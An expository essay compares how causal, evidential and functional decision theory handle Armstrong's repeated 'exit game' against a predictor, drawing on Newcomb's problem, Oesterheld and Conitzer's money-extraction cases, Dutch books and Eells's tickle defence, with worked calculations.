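# Learning from repeated play against a predictor: which decision theories can use the evidence

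## What is the game, and what do the decision theories say about it?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. The main theories give the same answer in most situations, but they differ in situations that contain a predictor, which is anything that forecasts the agent's choice better than chance and acts on the forecast. Many writers call the predictor Omega. Philosophers have argued about such cases since 1969, mostly about choices the agent makes only once. An agent that meets the same predictor many times also has a record of its wins and losses, and it isn't obvious which theories allow it to use that record.

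Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed a small game that isolates the question. He described it in a LessWrong post titled *Predictors exist: CDT going bonkers… forever*, which GreaterWrong, a mirror of the forum, dates to 14 January 2020. The game, which we will call the "exit game", is meant to expose a flaw in causal decision theory (CDT).

In each round the player says "zero", "one" or "leave", and the predictor forecasts the player's word. If the word matches the forecast, the player loses 1 unit of utility (a measure of how much the player values an outcome) and plays again. If the word differs from the forecast, the player gains 3 and the game ends. Saying "leave" gives the player 0 and ends the game. Armstrong allows the predictor to make its forecast after hearing the word, provided that it doesn't use that knowledge.

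Here are five rounds against a near-perfect predictor, for a player who never leaves and for one who leaves after two losses. In the first two rounds, both players say the same words and the predictor makes the same forecasts for both.

| Round | Forecast | Stayer's word | Stayer's total | Leaver's word | Leaver's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one | one | −1 | one | −1 |
| 2 | zero | zero | −2 | zero | −2 |
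| 3 | zero | zero | −3 | leave | −2 |
| 4 | one | one | −4 | (gone) | −2 |
| 5 | zero | zero | −5 | (gone) | −2 |

The results in the table are to be expected. If the predictor is 99% accurate in every round, independently of the other rounds, it has about a 95% chance of being right five times in a row. The stayer will win eventually, when the predictor errs, but will lose an average of 99 rounds first, so the stayer's expected total is 3 − 99 = −96. Against a perfect predictor, the stayer never stops losing.

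### Newcomb's problem, and why Armstrong wanted another case

Most of the literature starts from a different puzzle, which William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes it with the usual amounts of money. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already made her prediction and left. She put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box.

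There is a good argument for each choice. The argument for taking one box is that people who do so can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while people who take both can expect 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. The argument for taking both is that the million is already either in the box or not, and in either case taking both yields $1,000 more. Gardner gave his 1974 *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, to Nozick, who had read the letters responding to an earlier column. Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 would take one box, 37 would take both, and 22 proposed to cheat or rejected the conditions of the problem. In 2002, Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* still presented the paradox as no less perplexing than when it was invented.

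Newcomb's problem is hard to use as evidence against a theory because the losers don't agree that they made a mistake. People who take both boxes usually get $1,000, but the predictor had left their opaque box empty, so taking it alone would have got them nothing. They can argue that they made the best choice available and that the predictor rewards irrationality. Armstrong complained that many people do not accept Newcomb's problem as a failure of CDT. He wanted a case that shows the failure more plainly and is easier to grasp than Death in Damascus, an older puzzle in which a man must choose a city to hide in after Death has predicted his choice.

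The excuse is weaker in the exit game. "Leave" pays 0 whatever the predictor has forecast, so every player has a safe option from the start. The stayer ends up poorer than at the beginning, while the two-boxer only misses a prize that other people collected. The stayer can still reply that the other word would have won 3 in every round they lost, so perhaps they were right to play and only picked the wrong word. That reply is fair after one loss but much harder to accept after fifty.

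### Causal graphs and interventions

To state the theories exactly, we need causal graphs, which are diagrams of variables where an arrow from X to Y means that X directly influences Y. *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* gives a two-variable example from palmistry. Suppose that fate shapes the lines of the palm, so the graph is Fate → Palm. Suppose also that half of all people have a good fate, and that 90% of them have a long lifeline, compared with 10% of everyone else.

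A woman who looks at her hand and finds a long lifeline should raise her probability of a good fate from 50% to 90%. A woman who pays a surgeon to carve a long lifeline should leave hers at 50%. The surgery is an intervention: it sets a variable from outside, and so it cuts the arrows that lead into that variable. The usual notation, due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, marks an intervention with "do":

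P(good fate | long line) = 0.9

P(good fate | do(long line)) = 0.5

Arrows that lead out of the variable remain in place, so if some power could set a person's fate to "good", that person would have a 90% chance of a long lifeline.

The exit game needs a slightly larger graph. The player has a disposition, meaning whatever it is about the player that determines which word they give. One arrow runs from the disposition to the word, and another runs from the disposition to the forecast, because the predictor has studied the player. The word and the forecast together determine the payoff. No arrow connects the word and the forecast. They match because the word is a sign of the disposition that produced the forecast, just as a palm in the example is a sign of what produced the fate.

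### The three theories

All three theories multiply the value of each outcome by a probability, add up the results and pick the option with the highest total. Yudkowsky and Soares say the theories differ in how the agent should imagine the world in which it takes a given option. In the exit game, they differ only in the probability they assign to the forecast matching the word. We assume an accuracy of 99% and value the position after a loss at 0, since the player can always leave in the next round.

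Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act on whose performance the expected outcome is best, by ordinary conditional probability. The player asks how likely a forecast of "one" is, given that the word is "one". The answer is 0.99, so playing is worse than leaving:

EDT: 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (−1) = −0.96

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed the probability of everything that the act cannot cause. The player's word does not cause the forecast. The player therefore needs a probability for the forecast that stays the same whichever word comes out, just as the woman at the surgeon's keeps her 50%. If "zero" and "one" seem equally likely forecasts, either word has a match probability of one half, and playing is better than leaving:

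CDT: 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1

If the player thinks one forecast likelier than the other, the opposite word looks better still.

The case for CDT, which may seem perverse when stated so baldly, rests on examples like one that Nozick retold in Gardner's column. A man does not know which of two men was his father. One of them carried a gene that causes both death in one's mid-thirties and a bent for scholarship. The son would somewhat prefer an academic career to one in baseball. Nozick calls it "perfectly wild" to reason that he should choose baseball because scholars are more likely to have the gene. His choice of career may indicate who his father was, but it cannot change who his father was. Causal decision theorists hold that, in the same way, a player's choice may indicate the contents of Newcomb's box or the forecast in the exit game but cannot change them.

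Functional decision theory (FDT) is the rule of choosing as if one were setting the output of one's decision algorithm wherever that algorithm runs or somebody models it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of it to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one of them shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other will too, though neither influences the other. The FDT player asks what would follow if this very calculation came out as "one". The predictor's version of the calculation would then almost certainly come out as "one" as well:

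FDT: 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (−1) = −0.96

The figure for FDT is the same as for EDT, but the reasoning is different, and the two theories disagree in other cases. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a lesion that causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, where smoking itself is harmless. An EDT agent gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. An FDT agent smokes, as a CDT agent does, because the lesion, unlike the predictor, doesn't model anyone's decision.

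MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, express the three definitions as operations on one graph. EDT conditions on the act, CDT intervenes on the act, and FDT intervenes on the decision rule that produces the act. They also ask what data an agent would need to fill in the numbers, which matters a good deal for an agent that plays repeatedly.

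An EDT player only needs to observe what similar agents did when they faced the same problem and what they received. A CDT player needs something like a randomised trial, in which an outsider assigns the acts at random. MacDermott and colleagues add the condition that the predictor must not be able to foresee the assignments. In such a trial of the exit game, a coin hidden from the predictor would pick "zero" or "one", the forecast would match the coin half the time, and the average result would be a gain of 1 per round, the same figure as in the CDT line above. The stayer's five losses do not contradict this figure, because no outsider assigned those five words. A CDT player can thus accept every entry in the table and still regard it as the wrong kind of data for the decision.

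FDT requires an intervention on a decision rule that would change an algorithm's output everywhere at once, and nobody knows how to run that experiment. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that we cannot yet say, even in principle, how FDT agents could find out what they need to know. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this and call it perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. The −0.96 above therefore depends on the player already having a graph.

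### What "learning" may mean

People who argue about the exit game often ask whether the player "learns", and the word covers at least three different things.

One is forecasting the next result. After five losses a player may expect a sixth, but that expectation need not affect the choice. Nozick explained to Gardner's readers that a convinced two-boxer fully expects to get only $1,000 and takes both boxes anyway. Many of them had supposed that two-boxers were hoping to outwit the predictor.

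The player might also revise the causal model, starting with a graph that has no arrow from word to forecast and ending with one that does. Armstrong's *ACDT* (2020), posted a day after the exit game, sketches such an agent. The agent cuts the arrows into its decision, as a CDT agent would, but then considers adding arrows from the decision to other variables and tries to work out which graph is correct. Armstrong expects it to adopt an arrow from word to forecast after a few rounds and to leave quickly. He takes no position on whether the arrow represents backward causation or a more ordinary fact about predictors.

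The last is changing what one does, which can happen without a forecast or a graph. For example, a player might track the average payoff of each word and drop any word whose average falls below 0. It says "one" and loses, then says "zero" and loses, so only "leave" remains. The leaver in the table could be such a player, with no opinion about predictors.

Armstrong writes that the CDT player "can never learn that Omega is a good predictor of themselves", and so will go on playing and losing forever, although the same player can readily believe that Omega predicts other agents perfectly. This claim could be about the player's forecasts, causal model or conduct. If it is about forecasts, it looks doubtful, since Nozick's two-boxer forecasts a poor result. If it is about the causal model, it depends on whether an agent may redraw its graph and still count as a follower of CDT. If it is about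 conduct, we can test it by calculating whether any run of losses, however long, can bring the causal value of playing below the 0 that the player gets by leaving.

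## Why does causal decision theory keep playing after every loss?

Let p be the probability that a CDT player gives to a forecast of "zero", so that "one" has probability 1 − p. Saying "one" wins with probability p, and saying "zero" wins with probability 1 − p. If we again count the position after a loss as worth 0, the causal value of each word is:

"one": 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1

"zero": 3(1 − p) − p = 3 − 4p

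The two values add up to 2 whatever p is, so at least one of them is 1 or more. Leaving is worth 0. A CDT player therefore always finds a word that looks better than leaving, and says it.

A run of losses can change this result only by changing p. The stayer in our five rounds saw the forecasts one, zero, zero, one, zero, and might suspect that the predictor leans towards "zero". If the stayer raises p to 0.6, saying "one" is worth 1.4, and at p = 0.9 it is worth 2.6. Playing looks worst at p = 0.5, when the player has no idea which forecast is coming, and even then it is worth 1. Finding a lean in either direction therefore makes the player keener to play than having no idea.

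The predictor's accuracy, q, does not appear in these formulas, but it does affect the EDT player's value for either word, which is 3 − 4q and falls below 0 once q passes 3/4. Making a CDT player leave would require changing the stakes. With a prize W and a loss L, the values of the two words add up to W − L, so a CDT player who thinks both predictions equally likely leaves only if the loss is bigger than the prize.

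The formulas leave out the possibility that the predictor forecast "leave". Including it strengthens the case for playing, since either word would differ from that forecast and the player would win. A player who is certain of that forecast values each word at 3.

### A player who expects to lose

None of this makes the CDT player ignorant. Suppose it starts with no opinion about the predictor and then loses so often that it puts the accuracy at 99%. Its probabilities for the next round change like this:

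| Word and forecast | Before the first round | After many losses |
|---|---|---|
| Says "zero", forecast "zero" | 0.25 | 0.495 |
| Says "one", forecast "one" | 0.25 | 0.495 |
| Says "zero", forecast "one" | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Says "one", forecast "zero" | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Forecast "zero", whatever the word (p) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The player used to expect a match half the time and now expects one 99 times in 100. It would even bet on losing at reasonable odds. But p, the sum of the first and fourth lines, has not changed. An EDT player considering saying "one" compares the second line with the fourth and finds the odds 99 to 1 against winning, while a CDT player uses only the last line.

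The founders of the theory meant it to work this way. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, a new defence of CDT, Neal (2026) quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who wrote in 1981 that it is "essential" to use "unconditional credences" to calculate an act's value. An unconditional credence is a probability, like p, that stays the same whichever act the agent is considering. Lewis knew he could use conditional probabilities instead and deliberately left them out.

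*A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) uses Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about what a sleeper should believe when a coin toss decides how often she wakes, to construct a Dutch book against CDT. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one although together they guarantee a loss. The paper attributes the loss to the fact that outcomes can influence a CDT agent's decision even when the agent knows they are impossible. This diagnosis fits the exit game well, because a player who has come to trust a perfect predictor fully gives winning a probability of 0, yet the prize of 3 is the only reason to play.

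### Selling boxes to a CDT buyer

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, turn nearly the same structure into a way of making money. In their case, called Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 into each box she expected him not to buy. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75. The buyer has no coin or other random device that could surprise her.

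Whichever box he buys, it holds $3 with probability 0.25. On average he gets back $0.75 for his dollar, a loss of $0.25. An EDT agent makes this calculation and doesn't buy.

A CDT buyer calculates differently. He assigns probability p₁ to the seller having predicted that he would buy the first box, p₂ to the second, and p₀ to neither. The first box holds money if she predicted the second box or neither, so the probability that it does is p₂ + p₀. For the second box, the probability is p₁ + p₀. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is one half or more. That box is worth at least $1.50 to him, so he pays the dollar, expecting to gain at least $0.50.

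The buyer and the seller have the same information and agree about her accuracy. As Oesterheld and Conitzer observe, the buyer and seller also agree about the box as soon as he has paid for it. He then knows which box he chose and, as he knew in advance he would, concludes that it is probably empty and values it at $0.75.

The seller doesn't need to predict especially well. If she is right only 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. A CDT buyer still values the better box at $1.05 or more, but on average he gets back 0.45 × $2.10, or about $0.95. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that for any accuracy above one half, there is an amount that makes a CDT buyer expect a profit but lose money on average.

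In their second case, the buyer can act on what he knows. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and the buyer will face Adversarial Offer on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. He can't bind himself on Monday to refuse the boxes on Tuesday, but he can say no on both days, which costs nothing.

A CDT buyer pays the $0.20 because on Monday he treats Tuesday's purchase as an event to forecast. He expects to buy a box that will be empty three times out of four, for an average loss of $0.25, which is more than $0.20. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that only Tuesday's decision needs to follow CDT, so an EDT agent who knew that he would become a CDT agent overnight would pay too. The buyer thus accepts a certain loss to protect himself from a mistake that he foresees making otherwise.

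The exit game has the same feature on a larger scale. A player who stays in the game loses 96 units on average against a 99% predictor. A player who knew in advance that it would judge each round separately once inside would therefore pay up to 96 units to avoid entering, even though it could leave for free on the first move.

### Demski's Dutch book

The seller makes her offer before the sale because, as Oesterheld and Conitzer explain, a later offer might fail. If she waited until the buyer regretted buying a box and then offered to take it back for a small fee, a buyer who foresaw that he would return the box would have no reason to buy it.

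Abram Demski had found a way round this obstacle by January 2019. His *Dutch-Booking CDT* uses Death in Damascus, where the man can stay in the city or run. A CDT agent who is equally likely to do either thinks he has an even chance of surviving. A bookmaker lets him attach a side bet to his choice, which costs 1 and pays 3 if he survives. Because the bet is part of the act, the agent uses causal probabilities to price it. He expects a net gain of 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so he takes it.

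As soon as he has chosen, the bookmaker offers him 0.5 in return for a promise to pay 3 if he survives. The choice is now in the past, so the agent reasons about it as he would about any other fact. He sees no chance of surviving and accepts. If he survives, the two payments of 3 cancel, and if he dies, neither is due. In either case he has paid 1 and received 0.5.

Foreseeing the second trade doesn't help him, because the bookmaker offers it whether or not he took the first. So when he chooses, taking the side bet still looks 0.5 better than refusing it.

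The same pair of trades would work in the exit game, in the pause between the player's word and the announcement of the forecast. While choosing a word, a CDT player who gives even odds of winning values a ticket that pays 3 for a win at 1.5. Just after speaking, the player values it at 0.03. Oesterheld and Conitzer exploit the change in the agent's valuation between the day before a choice and the choice itself, whereas Demski exploits the change between the choice and the moment after. The agent makes the usual conditional forecast before and after choosing, and sets it aside only while choosing. In the exit game, the player has to choose again after every loss, and so sets the forecast aside again.

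Demski concluded that an agent's causal expectations should equal its evidential ones for any action it has some chance of taking. A commenter called Diffractor doubted that the argument supports so broad a conclusion. Suppose an agent can go left, worth 0, or right, worth −10. It would go right only if a cosmic ray disrupted its workings, which would lower the outcome's value by another 1,000. The causal value of going right is −10, and the conditional value is −1,010. To profit from the gap, the bookmaker has to get the agent to go right. But a bet large enough to do that gives the agent a good reason to go right, so going right is no longer evidence of a cosmic ray.

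Demski replied with much smaller bets in the opposite order. The bookmaker sells the agent a bet before the decision, when the agent prices it by conditional probability, and buys it back during the decision. The agent loses 0.9 millionths of a unit. One can reasonably question whether such a small loss matters, but the exit game doesn't depend on whether it does. The player in that game may well say either word, and its chance of winning is 50% by causal probability and 1% by conditional probability.

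### A player that looks ahead

Unlike Monday's buyer, the player in Armstrong's argument doesn't take its own future conduct into account. It counts the position after a loss as 0, even though it will stay and lose again. Armstrong's post doesn't work out whether a CDT player that looked ahead inside the game would still play forever, so the calculations here are our own.

Let d be the player's discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which it multiplies anything that happens one round later. We assume that the player gives itself even odds in the present round and expects the predictor to be right in every later round. We also assume that today's word has no effect on later forecasts. (Neal excludes such effects from Newcomb's problem by requiring that nobody care how today's choice might affect a later prediction, which probably means letting each person play only once.)

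Suppose first that the player expects its later selves to go on playing and losing forever. If it loses now, its total loss is 1 + d + d² + …, which comes to 1/(1 − d). If it wins now, it gets 3 and the game is over. Playing is therefore worth

0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1/(1 − d) = 1.5 − 0.5/(1 − d)

The value of playing is below 0 when d is greater than 2/3. A player with d = 0.5 values playing at 0.5 and stays, while a player with d = 0.9 values it at −3.5 and leaves at once. So Armstrong's claim that CDT players lose forever holds for players who are impatient or don't look ahead, but not for the player with d = 0.9.

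However, leaving undermines the player's reason for leaving, which was that it expected its later selves to stay. If it is the kind of player that leaves, its next self will presumably leave too, so losing this round means a loss of only 1, and playing is again worth 1. Neither staying nor leaving is a stable plan, because expecting to follow either one gives the player a reason to do the other.

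A less obvious plan can also be stable: the player plays three rounds and leaves in the fourth, but expects to play exactly three more if it somehow fails to leave. Suppose d = 0.9 and the player expects to play k more rounds after this one before leaving. Playing now is worth 1 if k is 0, 0.55 if k is 1, about 0.15 if k is 2, and about −0.22 if k is 3. The player therefore prefers to play in the first three rounds, when k is 2, 1 and then 0, and to leave in the fourth, when k would be 3. An observer might think the player had learned from its three losses, but it had planned to leave in the fourth round before the game began.

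Losses can influence a player that looks ahead if it doesn't know the predictor's accuracy at the start. If it expects to stay until it wins and estimates the accuracy at q, it prefers to leave as soon as

q > 1/2 + 1/(3d)

With d = 0.9, the threshold is about 87%. Suppose the player estimates q by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the predictor's record, which gives (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n straight losses. Its estimate passes the threshold after the sixth loss. So a CDT player can respond to its record, though in an odd way. It still thinks it has an even chance of winning the present round, but it leaves because it has learned how much it would lose in later rounds and expects its later selves to play them. The conclusion is no more stable than before, since it rests on the same expectation about those later selves.

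### How causalists defend the losses

One causalist reply that Oesterheld and Conitzer consider is that we shouldn't judge CDT by such cases because it wasn't designed for them, just as we don't judge a car by how it runs underwater. They admit there is little to say against this, but they expect few decision theorists to like it. Adversarial Offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show CDT at its best. And if CDT doesn't apply to agents whom others can predict, such as computer programs, we would still want a theory that does.

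They also note that nobody has much to gain by offering strangers a million dollars in a box, so a causalist can treat Newcomb's problem as a curiosity. But people do have a reason to set up a scheme that takes money from CDT agents.

Neal's defence of CDT further weakens the appeal to irrelevance. Neal argues that people could stage a Newcomb problem today with a moderately good predictor, and that taking both boxes would then be right. A causalist who agrees can hardly dismiss as irrelevant a seller who is right 75% of the time. For nearly perfect predictors, however, Neal argues that only a simulation of the player's thoughts could be so accurate, and that a player who might be the simulation has a causal reason to take one box. If that is right, the derivation at the start of this section would need changes for a 99% predictor, because it assumes that the word cannot cause the forecast,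 but it would still hold for an ordinary predictor working from statistics.

A causalist could also add risk aversion to the theory. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, considers a case by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells in which the agent can take an envelope with $40 or one of two boxes. A predictor has put $100 in the box she expects the agent not to take. An ordinary CDT agent values the better box at $50 or more, so it leaves the envelope, which seems unwise. Solomon points out that a risk-averse CDT agent can take the envelope, and that a causalist who considers risk aversion irrational can reject the intuition that the agent should take it.

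It takes more caution to leave the exit game. Suppose an agent gives an even chance of the better outcome a weight of w instead of one half, and gives the worse outcome the rest. It takes the envelope if w is below 0.4, but it leaves the exit game only if w is below 0.25. More importantly, losing does nothing to w. A player cautious enough to leave at even odds after fifty losses was cautious enough to leave before the first. (Oesterheld and Conitzer mention another cautious buyer, who refuses to settle on a single probability and judges each box by the worst one he considers possible.)

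Some causalists question whether losing money is evidence of irrationality. Weatherson's *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024) describes a game in which an EDT player does worse than a follower of Dmitri Gallow's version of CDT. A coin lands where only the player can see it. The player says "up" or "down", and a demon who has predicted the player's strategy tries to guess the coin. After heads, "up" is better on any theory. After tails, an EDT player says "down", which very probably earns the highest payoff still available. But this strategy reveals to the demon how the coin fell, and the player averages 42. A follower of Gallow's theory says "up" in both cases. The demon then has to guess blindly, one of its wrong guesses pays the player 400, and the player averages 127.

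Weatherson concludes that defenders of EDT can't consistently appeal to higher average winnings. That seems right for Newcomb's problem, but it has less force against Adversarial Offer, because his EDT player earns less than someone else without losing anything. Oesterheld and Conitzer concede that for every theory there is some problem in which its followers earn less than a rival's. They object that the CDT buyer loses money when he could have kept all of it by walking away. They also remark that Dutch books are among the most influential arguments for maximising expected utility, and CDT is a form of expected utility maximisation. It would be odd to accept Dutch book arguments for maximising expected utility but reject them when they count against CDT.

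A causalist may defend the $0.20 payment by saying that Monday's and Tuesday's buyers see the matter from different positions because they choose at different times. CDT agents also change their choice over time in Newcomb's problem. Before the predictor examines them, they will pay to commit to taking one box, but afterwards they will take both. Few people regard this as a serious inconsistency, because the agents can influence the contents only before the examination. EDT agents change their minds in a similar way if both boxes are transparent. They want to commit to taking one box before they look, but they take both once they have seen the money.

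Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that nothing happens between Monday and Tuesday to justify the change, since the seller made her prediction on Sunday and the buyer learns nothing new about the boxes. His valuation changes only because Tuesday's choice is now in the present instead of the future. They add that decision theorists don't yet know how much cases with several choices can prove, and that Adversarial Offer without the opt-out involves only one choice.

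The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who favours CDT, has the best answer to the point about Monday and Tuesday. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a blog post on a book by Arif Ahmed, he argues that an agent controls only its present act and should treat its future acts like another person's. Two people in a prisoner's dilemma may both betray each other although both would have done better by cooperating. Neither could have brought about the better result alone, so neither can be criticised for missing it. Similarly, Monday's buyer can't control Tuesday's buyer, and it may be sensible to pay $0.20 to keep the boxes away from Tuesday's buyer.

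This excuses Monday's buyer but not Tuesday's, who makes a single choice and could refuse. It also doesn't excuse the player in the exit game, who could leave in any round without help from its later selves. Schwarz doesn't defend Tuesday's purchase, and says in *More troublesome sequential choices* that he sees no appeal in the idea that buying a box is right. He thinks Oesterheld and Conitzer use the wrong version of CDT, one that relies on the probabilities the buyer had before deliberating. In the version he prefers, a choice must be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best when the agent makes it, and buying either box fails that test.

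But refusing doesn't pass it either, so the causalist has a reply to the buyer who refuses. If the seller expected him to refuse, she put $3 in both boxes. He has declined to pay $1 for a box that very probably holds $3. A player who leaves the exit game is in the same position if the predictor expected this, because either word would have won. Schwarz makes a similar point about a case of Gallow's in which CDT agents always pay $60 to swap one box for another. If we watched many rounds with the boxes open, we would see that the predictor puts worse contents in the boxes that CDT agents will pick, and that EDT agents turn down a swap that would have earned them money.

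The problem with this reply is that hardly anyone can collect the money. The boxes are full for people who refuse them, but the seller leaves a box empty for the kind of buyer who reasons that he should therefore take it. A causalist can correctly insist that the man who refused would have gained by buying on that occasion, but buyers who act on this reasoning lose an average of $0.25 each time.

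## How do evidential and functional decision theory come to leave the game?

An EDT player can learn to leave the exit game. It values either word at 3 − 4q, where q is its estimate of the predictor's accuracy, so every loss that raises this estimate lowers that value.

Suppose first that the player knows q and considers playing until it wins. It would play 1/(1 − q) rounds on average and lose all but the last, so it expects q/(1 − q) losses. The plan is therefore worth

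3 − q/(1 − q)

The expected gain from playing until the first win is 2 if the predictor guesses at random. It is positive only if the predictor's accuracy q is below 3/4, because the player then expects fewer than three losses before winning the prize of 3. A single round also breaks even at q = 3/4, so a player who knows q either leaves at once or stays until it wins.

### Learning the accuracy from losses

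Now suppose the player doesn't know q. At the start it considers every accuracy from 0 to 1 equally likely, and it assumes the accuracy is the same in every round and for both words. After n straight losses its estimate is again (n + 1)/(n + 2).

| Losses so far | Estimate of q | Value of one more round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 0 |
| 3 | 4/5 | −1/5 |
| 4 | 5/6 | −1/3 |

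The player is indifferent after two losses and prefers to leave after three.

Looking further ahead doesn't make a player stay longer in the exit game. An unpromising restaurant can be worth trying because you can go back if the food is good, but a win in the exit game ends it. The player reaches another round only by losing, and after a loss the next round looks worse than the last one did. So once a single round isn't worth playing, a plan to play several rounds isn't either. Looking ahead does raise the game's value at the beginning from 1 to 7/6, because half the time the player will reach a second round worth 1/3.

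This holds for any opinion about q the player starts with, since a loss never lowers the estimate. But the number of losses it takes can vary a lot. If our player had first watched the predictor get nine hits and nine misses against other people, and thought those games relevant to its own, it would become indifferent only after 20 losses. A player who is certain that nobody can beat chance will never leave, whatever its decision theory.

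Leaving early has a cost when the losses were only bad luck. Against an opponent who guesses at random, the game is worth 2 to anyone who stays until they win. A player who leaves after two losses will quit with probability 1/4, and so gives up half a unit on average. Here is what three rules earn against opponents of different accuracy:

| Accuracy | Leave after two losses | Leave after three losses | Never leave |
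|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2 |
| 75% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | −1.14 | −1.63 | −6 |
| 99% | −1.91 | −2.85 | −96 |

A player who has left a guesser gets no further results, so it never finds out that leaving was a mistake. This is a drawback of a rule that otherwise looks like a low-risk precaution.

### Why should past losses count?

EDT doesn't by itself imply that the next round will resemble the previous ones. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula for the theory, the agent picks the act with the highest expected value, given that act and everything it has observed. They note that the formula doesn't specify where a consistent set of initial beliefs comes from. We filled the gap by assuming that the predictor has one fixed accuracy. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) treats this as the main difficulty for any decision theory: an agent needs a reasonable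 way to get from its data to a model of what would happen if it acted differently.

The player behaves differently under other assumptions. If it estimates the accuracy separately for "zero" and "one", it becomes indifferent only after losing twice with each word. A player might also decide that it lost the first three rounds because it chose carelessly, and that it is now thinking properly for the first time. Its current choice would then be a new kind with no track record, so it would be worth 1 again. If the player finds a new excuse like this after every loss, it will never leave, even though it follows EDT faithfully.

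### The tickle defence

In the 1980s, the philosopher Ellery Eells gave a more principled reason for ignoring the correlation. He tried to show that EDT, properly applied, agrees with CDT about Newcomb's problem. Huttegger (2023) explains the idea with an example in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. Suppose you feel a tickle in your little finger exactly when the predictor has put the million in the box. Once you have checked for the tickle, your choice gives you no further evidence about the box, so the tickle "screens off" the contents from the choice.

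Real tickles are rare, but Eells thought that a rational agent always has a substitute, the "metatickle", which is knowledge of its own beliefs and desires. Something about the agent must lead both to its choice and to the prediction. Eells assumed that this common cause can influence a rational person's choice only by way of that person's beliefs and desires. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, puts the argument into formulas. Let C be the common cause, A the act, S the state of the world (here, what the predictor has done) and T a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires. Eells's assumption is that

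P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not C)

So for an agent who knows T, the common cause carries no information about the act. It follows that the act carries none about the common cause, and therefore none about the state:

P(S | A and T) = P(S | T)

An EDT agent who knows its own mind will then take both boxes.

The same reasoning would keep an EDT player in the exit game. If its word gives it no evidence about the forecast, it values the two words as a CDT player does, and one of them always has a higher expected value than leaving. The EDT player leaves only if introspection doesn't screen off its word from the forecast.

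There are good reasons to think Eells's assumption would fail here. It is least plausible when an agent likes both options equally, and "zero" and "one" pay the same, so the player's beliefs and desires may give it no reason to prefer either. A habit or a whim then has to settle the choice, and a predictor who has studied the player's habits can foresee the word even if the player can't.

Repeated play also lets the player test Eells's assumption, which an agent facing a single Newcomb choice can only take on trust. Suppose introspection did reveal everything the forecast depends on. A player who noticed itself leaning towards "one" could conclude that the predictor had probably forecast "one", say "zero", and usually win. With no leaning, it would still win half the time. The chance of ten straight losses would therefore be at most 1 in 1,024. So a player who examines its own mind before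 every round and still loses ten in a row has strong evidence that the predictor is using something the player's introspection misses.

*Metatickles and Ratificationism* grants Eells, for the sake of argument, that deliberation removes the misleading correlation, but objects that deliberation may still settle on the wrong act. Eells's conclusion follows when the rational act is dominant, that is, better than the others whatever the state, as taking both boxes is. The exit game and Death in Damascus have no dominant act, so the objection applies to both.

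Huttegger proposes a more detailed account of how the agent comes to know its own mind. The agent assigns probabilities to its own acts, treats them as evidence about the state, recalculates the value of each act, and shifts towards the better one. As it deliberates, the correlation between act and state fades. Huttegger argues that EDT and CDT then disagree only when the agent expects to be less than fully effective at carrying out its decisions.

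Khan applied this model to Death in Damascus, with survival worth 10 and fleeing to Aleppo reducing the payoff by 1. An ordinary EDT agent stays in Damascus, since Death will be waiting in either city and staying avoids the loss of 1. Some causalists recommend fleeing with a probability of 0.474. In Newcomb's problem, Huttegger's agent reaches the same decision however its correlation fades. Khan proves that in Death in Damascus the decision can depend on exactly how the correlation fades, which the theory doesn't specify. The same problem probably arises with "zero" and "one".

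But EDT agents can lose money by acting on correlations. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a woman who hears a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. A perfect predictor known for honesty sends her a letter explaining that he writes only if either the house is sound and she will pay him $1,000 on reading the letter, or the house has termites and she won't pay. If she follows EDT, she pays because paying would be a sign that the house is sound, and she does so even if she knows her own mind perfectly. CDT and FDT agents refuse because paying has no effect on whether the house has termites.

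She wouldn't learn from experience to stop paying either. Every time she gets a letter and pays, she will find that her house is sound. Her record is accurate, like the record of losses in the exit game, but here it leads her to keep losing money.

### Estimates for acts the player has stopped taking

After the third loss, our EDT player expects to leave. To confirm that leaving is best, it needs to know how likely the predictor is to match "one" if it says "one". By the usual definition, this is the probability that the player says "one" and the predictor matches it, divided by the probability that the player says "one". If the player is certain that it won't say "one", this means dividing zero by zero.

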